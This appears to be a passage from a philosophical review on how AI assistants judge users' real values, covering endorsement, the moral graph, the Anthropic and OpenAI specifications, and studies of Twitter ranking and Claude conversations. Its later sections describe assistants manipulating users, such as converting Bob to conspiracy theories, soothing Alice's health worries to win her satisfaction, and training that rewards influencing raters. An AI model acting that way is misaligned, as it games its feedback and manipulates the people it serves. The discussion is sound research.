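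Each preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong calls preferences about preferences, including second-order desires, "meta-preferences." A meta-preference raises or lowers the weight of the preferences it concerns, and the system then combines all the preferences into a single ranking of possible outcomes.

Suppose Jim's pull toward equality has a weight of 10, his commitment to his own race has a weight of 6, and his wish to be rid of the pull lowers its weight by 3. The pull still outweighs the commitment, 7 to 6. If the wish lowered the pull's weight by 5, the commitment would outweigh it. Armstrong explicitly allows a strong attachment, such as love for a particular person or empathy for an enemy, to survive a weak wish to be without it. But on Frankfurt's view, Jim doesn't identify with his pull toward equality, however strong it is.

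This partly answers Watson's objection that a second-order desire is just one more desire, since Armstrong can agree and treat such a desire as one consideration among many. The result depends on facts about Jim, not on whether equality is good, so a bad urge of the same strength would get the same treatment. But the addict's craving may be at least as strong as Jim's sympathy, and then the system has to count the craving as the addict's preference too. To get a different answer, Armstrong would have to measure strength by something other than the force of an urge, or give more weight to the addict's wish to be rid of the craving.

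Some people may also have views about how a system should combine their preferences. Armstrong mentions philosophers who want higher-order preferences to count for more, and he would let such views affect the method. The designers still choose the initial method, and he accepts that they may have to rely on their own judgment, since most people have never considered the question.

### Reasons and roles

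Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong place to start. A preference is only a person's ranking of one option above another, and without the reasons for that ranking, it is hard to predict what she would endorse in a new situation. They would rather have systems model the reasons behind her choices, especially thick evaluative concepts such as beauty, humor and health, which both describe a thing and evaluate it.

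One model divides a decision into three stages. A person first evaluates her options by several separate standards, then compares the results if she can, and finally acts on the comparison. Sometimes she can't rank the options, for example when she could stay poor in a democracy or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A system using this model could record that Jim's loyalty to his race conflicts with his concern for other people, without deciding which should prevail.

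The model might also distinguish Jim from the addict. If Jim's pull toward equality is a response to other people's suffering, it reflects a reason even if he can't state it, as Arpaly says of Huckleberry Finn. The addict's craving may reflect only the relief of satisfying it. But a racist impulse can also be a response to something, such as a fear of losing status. A designer who counts suffering as a reason but not status is making a moral judgment, and one who counts both has to go back to measuring their strength.

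Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by everyone with a stake in its conduct. The question about the addict then becomes what a good assistant may do when he asks where to buy the drug. The answer could depend on the law, the danger to him, respect for his choices and what he values.

This avoids having to settle every conflict in a person's mind, but it still requires judgments about values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that deciding whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. So an assistant that aims to be helpful still needs some view of which of the addict's goals count.

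### Articulated values and the moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, have each participant talk to a chatbot about how an AI model should respond in a particular situation, such as when someone asks for advice about an abortion. The conversation is meant to bring out what the participant thinks the model should pay attention to, which the chatbot summarizes on a values card. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one card's value to another's would have become wiser. The researchers combine these judgments into a "moral graph", in which each link connects a values card to one that participants consider wiser for a particular situation.

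"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" reports a test of a method in which a chatbot helps people write their values on cards, and participants' judgments of which values are wiser are combined into a graph. The test used a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. About 89 percent of the participants felt that the process represented them well, and about the same proportion thought the final graph was fair, even if other people hadn't judged their own value the wisest. These figures suggest that people with different opinions can accept the procedure. They are weaker evidence that the cards record what participants valued beforehand, because the chatbot helped them find the words and may have influenced what they said.

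This method openly uses observers' moral opinions. Suppose that under Jim's card, a model should consider what is good for his race, and most participants judge that a card about treating everyone fairly is wiser. A model that follows the graph will act on fairness, without anyone having to claim that Jim valued it all along. The model then no longer serves Jim's values, a drawback that Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman accept because they fear that models that simply obey their operators would, for example, create addictive products.

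Asking people for their values also gives a system a chance to influence their answers. *Constructive Alignment* points out that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects their agency looks the same as one that succeeds by changing what they want. A test of endorsement has a similar weakness, because a system could pass it either by helping the unwilling addict quit or by persuading him to be a willing addict. His later approval wouldn't show that the system had treated him well. To rule out such persuasion, designers would need to say which influences on a person's attitudes are acceptable, as well as which of the resulting attitudes count.

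### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Companies that already offer AI assistants have to give them some guidance about users' values. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses the text in training them. OpenAI publishes a similar document for its own models, the *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version), which distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can change.

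Both companies want their models to look beyond the literal request. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up her desktop and loses all her files. Like Fred with his boxes, she asked for one thing as a means to another, and it's easy to say what she wanted. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider the goal behind a request, so if someone asks it to fix one bug, it should also mention others it notices.

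The two companies emphasize different things when a user's aims conflict. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, but also to give weight to their long-term flourishing. They consider dependence on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, a user who only wants working code may be content never to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Askell and colleagues want Claude to show that it cares about the person having other support too.

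OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that its models should help users "make their own best decisions". The models should try to understand a user's goals and give critical feedback without "steering users with an agenda". The October 2025 *Model Spec* also tells the assistant not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI, too, therefore limits what an assistant may do to please a user, but it puts more emphasis on leaving decisions to the user.

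In many cases the two documents would lead to the same advice. If a woman says she is trying to stop gambling and asks for betting tips the next evening, a model following either document could remind her of what she said and ask whether she has changed her mind. This response is reasonable even if neither company has decided what she values deep down.

A harder case would be Jim asking for help getting rid of his sympathy for people of other races, a change he endorses after thinking about it. Concern for his well-being gives Claude no obvious reason to refuse, since he might be more comfortable among his neighbors without that sympathy. But Anthropic says its deeper intention is for Claude to behave "safely and ethically", so Claude could refuse because of the harm to other people, without telling Jim that he really values equality.

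## What happens when a system or its raters judge what people really value

A company can tell its assistant to respect what users value, but a person or model still has to judge what a particular user values. The participants who read about Jim were more willing to attribute a good value than a bad one. If the people or models that make these judgments do the same, the assistant may follow their morality while its designers believe it follows the user's values.

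### Where an observer's judgment can enter

A designer acts as an observer when she defines what her system should serve, because she decides whether repeated choices, considered statements or something else will count as a person's values. Her examples may mislead her. If she thinks mostly about gamblers who want to stop, she will find it obvious that people's considered aims matter more than their urges, and she may not notice that she also disapproves of gambling.

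People who label training data are in much the same position as participants in a vignette study. Suppose a company shows them a conversation between Susan and an assistant and asks which of two replies better serves what she really wants. Raters who see nothing wrong with premarital sex may choose the reply that treats her guilt as left over from childhood, while Mormon raters may choose the one that takes it seriously. If the company trains a model on their choices, the model will learn the majority's view of what Susan really wants. Each label records only the rater's choice, so the company won't see the effect of moral opinion unless it compares raters who hold different moral views, as Knobe and Roedder did.

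A model also judges users itself when it uses a request to work out what they want. If it keeps notes about them, it may rely on the same judgment in later conversations.

Raters' opinions still have an effect even if the company defines someone's values as whatever she would endorse on reflection. The raters have to guess what she would endorse, and on Kauppinen's account, they will tend to guess things they consider good.

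### Serving behavior, endorsement or the good

A system could serve the values a person acts on, the values she endorses, or the values an observer thinks are good. The table shows how these aims would differ in three kinds of conflict. Its entries are inferences from the experiments on human observers, not results from testing any system.

| Conflict | Serving behavior | Serving endorsement | Serving what the observer thinks good |
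|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed good aim, bad urge: an addict who wants to quit but keeps taking the drug | Helps him get the drug | Helps him quit | Helps him quit |
| Endorsed bad aim, good urge: the Jim who lives among racists | Follows his principles or his pull toward equality, whichever he acts on more | Helps him lose the pull | Helps him keep the pull |
| Neutral conflict: a student who is drawn to subject A but thinks she should study B | Suggests more of A, if she spends her evenings on it | Helps her concentrate on B | Has no preference |

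If a designer tests her system only on people like the addict, she can't tell whether it tracks endorsement or morality, because it would give the same help either way. Compulsive scrolling and overeating have the same problem as test cases, since both the person with the urge and most observers disapprove of it.

Jim's case separates endorsement from morality. But a system might refuse to help him because of the harm to other people, whatever it takes his values to be, so the designer should also ask it what Jim values. In the student's case, neither option is morally better. If the system helps her concentrate on B, it is probably following what she endorses. If it encourages A, it may be going by her behavior, or it may tend, as Knobe says most people do, to see the unreflective desire as the truer one.

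Real observers only partly fit the last column. They will say that a contented racist values the advancement of his own race, however much they deplore it. A system that copied their judgments would depart from reflective endorsement mainly when someone was conflicted, as Jim is, so in most conversations it would look like a system that follows endorsement.

### Asking people what they want to see

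Social media companies have to choose between serving people's behavior and serving what people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's ranking algorithm served behavior, because it predicted which tweets a user would reply to, share or linger over. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

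The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward political opponents (by 0.24). Users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall, but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18 standard deviations). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm is on. For political tweets, then, what kept people reading differed from what they said they wanted.

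This looks like the addict's kind of conflict, in which people disown a bad habit. However, Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether she had said she wanted to see more like them, and an outside observer would find the ten highest-ranked tweets less admirable than that comparison suggests. They were less hostile than the algorithm's selection, but almost entirely because fewer of them attacked the user's own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same.

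When people could say what they wanted, many apparently still wanted to read attacks on their opponents. Someone who expects considered preferences to be decent would have predicted otherwise. The evidence is limited, though, because a quick answer about a tweet involves much less thought than reflective endorsement does. The users also had few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of them, so the selection may have included little civil material from the other side.

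Milli and colleagues also tried a version that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets. Ties were common because users could only answer yes, no or indifferent. This version greatly reduced hostility toward opponents without showing users more tweets from their own side. It never replaced a tweet that a user wanted with one she had rated lower, so the researchers could reduce hostility without claiming that users preferred civility deep down.

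They also had GPT-4 judge which tweets were hostile, and the overall results were similar to those based on the users' judgments. This is somewhat reassuring about using a model as a rater, though hostility is usually visible in a tweet's text, which doesn't show what a reader values.

### Measuring authenticity in conversations with Claude

Before Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) could study whether an assistant was leading users away from their own values in *Who's in Charge?*, they had to decide what counts as a user's own values. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might mislead her about whether endangered species live there, pressure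 her into ranking economic needs above the forest, or draft a public comment that doesn't express her position.

By values they mean deeper guiding principles that shape a person's judgments across many situations, and they hold that each person must discover her own. The definition doesn't require these principles to be good, so the concept is descriptive. But they also write about people's capacity to sense directly what matters to them, and what a person senses may conflict with her guiding principles. Huckleberry Finn should turn Jim in according to his principles, but he senses that Jim matters. The definition doesn't settle which of these is authentic, so a rater who applied it to Huck would have to decide, and her opinion of slavery could easily influence her.

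Sharma and colleagues mostly avoided this difficulty. Because someone's authentic values are rarely clear from a transcript, they looked instead for the potential for distortion, such as a user handing moral judgments over to the assistant. They used one Claude model to screen out irrelevant conversations and another to rate the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Regularly asking the assistant for verdicts like "tell me if I'm a good person" counts as moderate, and telling it "I only trust your ethical guidance" counts as severe.

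The screening also removed users who showed malicious intent, because the researchers think a model should not empower harmful aims. They were open about this moral limit and applied it before any judgment about authenticity. As a result, we can't learn much from the study about how a model judges bad values, since the screening would have removed many of the people who hold them.

The researchers applied this method to 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025.

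| What the researchers measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |
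| Signs that a user had acted against her values | 0.018% |

Although the percentages are small, Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs.

These figures depend on how well a model can rate conversations. The researchers report that over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all those that humans didn't rate "severe". They also warn against treating their figures as precise.

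The last row of the table relies mainly on regret. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and came back to say things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Regret is reasonable evidence that people have acted against their values, and those who feel it usually wish they had sent a kinder or more honest message, as an observer would hope. But Huck regrets lying to protect Jim. If we took his regret at face value, we would conclude that saving his friend went against his values.

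Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false because of the conversation. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that a user had actually made a value judgment or acted against her values, and those signs often included regret.

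A company that trained its model to earn thumbs up might therefore encourage people to let the model judge for them. The data don't show that users preferred this to an alternative, because users rated whole conversations and never saw a different reply. They may also have been glad of practical help that came with it. Still, a thumbs up at the end of a conversation is a poor measure of what someone would endorse on reflection.

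Companies often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer. The researchers tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgment. Claude generated 32 replies for each conversation, and the preference model picked the best from larger and larger samples of them. Picking from larger samples didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much. So this preference model didn't favor such replies as strongly as the users' ratings might suggest, but it didn't reduce them much either.

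Another Claude model had decided which replies were disempowering, and it sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". A user might follow the advice with or without the phrase. If a company trained a model on labels like these, the model could learn to add polite phrases about the user's judgment without helping her rely on it more.

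### Whether language models share the asymmetry

The evidence for the valuing asymmetry comes from human participants. It is a hypothesis that language models show it too, but there are some reasons to expect that they do. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models often responded to moral scenarios much as people do. Models also learn from human writing, where Phillips and colleagues found that people mostly use the verb "values" for things they approve of. A model could pick up that association without having any view about true selves.

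However, developers train assistants to be even-handed about users' beliefs, which might weaken the asymmetry or only hide it. When asked directly, an assistant might say that the two Jims are alike, but still treat them differently when helping them.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models gave more weight than the Americans did to care and fairness, and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity. If models do read their own morality into users, a model with these priorities might read Susan as the people in the Manhattan park did, because objections to premarital sex often appeal to sanctity. It would then tend to misread religious users more than secular ones.

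Better models may not solve this problem. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites research in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* found that each company's larger and more capable models were further from the human answers. The findings may differ because the studies used different models and measures.

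Researchers could test for the asymmetry fairly easily by giving a model many pairs of stories like those about Jim. They should write new stories, since the published ones may be in the model's training data. They could also have the model talk to simulated users and then write a note about what each user values, to guide later conversations. If the model writes "values fairness" about a user who disowns his egalitarian feelings, but doesn't write "values his own group" about one who disowns his prejudice, it has treated the two users differently. A note is a better test than a request for help, because a model can refuse a harmful request without misjudging what the user values.

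### Following endorsement

When a user's urges conflict with her principles, one policy is for the assistant to defer to whatever she endorses. This has the advantage of treating people alike when observers disagree about morality. A religious user who wants help keeping a fast and a former believer who wants help giving up fasting would both get it, whatever the raters thought of fasting. Companies serve people from many moral traditions, so they have good reason to want a rule that doesn't depend on their raters' traditions.

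Under this policy, an assistant would also help Jim become a more consistent racist. It could refuse because of the people he would harm, but that would add a moral limit to the policy of deferring to endorsement.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned that once we divide a person into a real, rational self and a lower, impulsive self, someone else can claim to speak for the real one. Rulers can then force people to act against their actual wishes and claim to be doing what those people really want. Frankfurt and Watson divide people in a similar way, although for a different purpose. Someone could use such a division to defend a system that locked an addict in his house, by saying that it was obeying the part of him that matters.

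Berlin's warning has more force if the system relies on what the addict *would* approve of under better conditions than if it relies on approval he has actually expressed and lets him withdraw it. This is because he can't easily contradict a claim about what he would approve of.

Behavioral welfare economists have run into a similar problem. They often treat people's inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what people would choose with full information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this "preference purification" and criticize it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that it assumes each of us has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, whose choices our psychology distorts, and that economists have given no good psychological reason to think this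 agent exists.

One of their examples is a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on how the food is displayed. Even if he knew everything relevant and reasoned perfectly, he might still feel more like having cake when it is in front of him. This needn't involve any error, and if it doesn't, removing his errors won't reveal which he really prefers. Relatedly, Jahn and Beck argue that most behavioral welfare economics assumes a layer account, on which valuing is an inner state behind what people do.

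This criticism most damages proposals based on idealized values. It matters less for the addict, who says clearly and repeatedly that he wants to quit, than for Jim, who might endorse different things depending on whether he had just talked to his neighbors or to the people they mistreat. An assistant that tried to remove the effects of both conversations might find no settled view left.

### Letting moral judgment guide interpretation

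Another policy lets an observer's moral beliefs influence how she interprets the user. This is often sensible, though it may sound biased. Some users in the most severe crises that Sharma and colleagues studied wrote things like "I wish I never had kids". An assistant that recorded this as a considered wish would probably be misreading an exhausted parent. We can reasonably expect most parents to care about their children, and that expectation should affect how we interpret what a parent says in a crisis.

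However, the expectation has to remain a belief about this particular person that evidence can overturn. If the parent says the same thing calmly over several months, the assistant should take the statement more seriously. An observer with a moralized concept of valuing might never do so, because she treats the goodness of loving one's children as a reason to say that the parent values them, whatever the parent says.

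Berlin's warning applies most directly to this policy. An assistant that decides Jim really values equality could work against his stated wishes and count that as helping him. The people who designed it might agree, since they would probably attribute the same value to him. They would then not think they had overridden him, so they would have no reason to ask whether they were entitled to.

### Asking, and keeping moral limits separate

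The assistant could also ask. If the student is torn between two subjects, it can say that she seems to keep returning to A and ask whether she wants help with that or with B. Asking takes little effort, lets her correct a wrong guess, and works best when morality doesn't settle the question. Sharma and colleagues similarly propose that assistants occasionally check in with their users, as people do with one another.

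But many of the users who most need to work out what they value don't want to be asked. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgments, nearly all involved users who sought the assistant's verdict on questions like whether they were in the wrong. If the assistant responds with a question, they may be annoyed and rate it badly. Their answers may also depend on how and when the assistant asks, which makes Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's argument relevant here.

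The remaining policy is to record a person's attitudes as accurately as possible and apply moral limits openly, as a separate step. For Jim, the record would include his principles, his pull toward equality and his wish to lose that pull, without marking any of them as his real values. If he asks for help losing the pull, the assistant can refuse because of the likely harm to other people, and tell him that this is the reason.

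Berlin distinguished between saying that we are forcing someone for his own good and saying that his real self agrees, so we aren't forcing him. He thought the first claim could sometimes be justified, but the second hides the need for justification. Keeping the moral step separate lets Jim see that he has been refused and lets others argue about whether the refusal was right. The tie-breaking rule on Twitter has the same advantage, since anyone who thinks it unfair can object to the rule itself.

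This seems the best of the four policies for conflicts like Jim's, but it doesn't remove the observer's opinions altogether, because someone has to write the moral limits and may make them too strict. Susan's decision about sex with her fiancé mainly concerns the two of them, so there is little reason to limit what an assistant may do for her, but a designer with strong views might disagree. The moral step can also affect the record, since a model that is going to refuse a request may give a less accurate description of the person making it. Such inaccuracies are easier to notice when the record includes what someone says, does and feels, and leaves out any verdict about what she "really values".

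### When the system has shaped what people endorse

All of these policies rely in some way on what people say or feel about their own desires, and an assistant can change what they say and feel. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health does this better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt. She is satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

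The usual mathematical model of a decision problem has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. The designer then has to choose which states of mind will judge the outcome. If *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*a*) is how good action *a* is according to someone in state θ, three of the possibilities are to maximize:

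- the sum of *R*<sub>θₜ</sub>(*aₜ*), where each action *aₜ* is judged by the person as she is at that time
- the sum of *R*<sub>θ₀</sub>(*aₜ*), where the person as she was at the start judges everything
- the sum of *R*<sub>θ_H</sub>(*aₜ*), where the person as she is at the end judges everything

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. He would judge the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who judges each later showing at +100. If he judges each action at the time, the total after three showings is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does best by converting him. If the final Bob judges everything, even the first showing counts as +100, so converting him raises the total immediately.

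Letting the original Bob judge everything would protect him here, but the same rule would keep anyone who starts out with bad or mistaken preferences from outgrowing them. It can also work against the person himself. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would come to hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

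When companies train a language model on human feedback, people usually judge a reply after reading it. Carroll and colleagues compare this to letting the final self judge, because the reply may already have flattered or misled the rater. So a company can train a model to influence its raters even when its questions and their answers are sincere.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. The most cautious allows a system to act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This protects Bob, but it would often prevent the system from helping the unwilling addict. If he could become a willing addict, that possible self would object to his quitting. A designer who ignored that self would have to explain why it doesn't count.

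*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence of how much an assistant could change what people endorse. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to the different groups of humans. In a separate experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

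The experiments concern policies and donations, so we can only infer that a system could change someone's attitude toward her own desires as easily. People may have thought much longer about their addictions than about a policy. The researchers also told the systems to persuade, and an assistant might not have that aim. But an assistant may talk to the same person every day for years, and Carroll and colleagues argue that training could reward influence that nobody asked for.

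The way the systems persuaded people makes it hard to write a rule against such influence. Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that the advantage came from providing more information faster. An AI system limited to messages of human length at human speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Yet proposals based on idealized values also recommend giving people more information. A designer can't simply forbid persuasion while permitting information, and would have to consider whether the information was true and whether the system had selected it to favor one side.

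Those questions don't always settle whether influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence in Bob's case can seem desirable if we change the story but keep the mathematics the same. Suppose an assistant tells Jim true things about the people his neighbors mistreat, and he gives up his racist principles. Jim would have hated this change beforehand but is grateful for it afterward. Another assistant might lead an egalitarian toward racism, using facts that are also true but carefully selected. Most observers would call the first change education and the second manipulation. The selection of facts may justify part of that difference, but to find out how much, we would have to ask how they would judge Jim's change if his assistant had selected the facts just as carefully.
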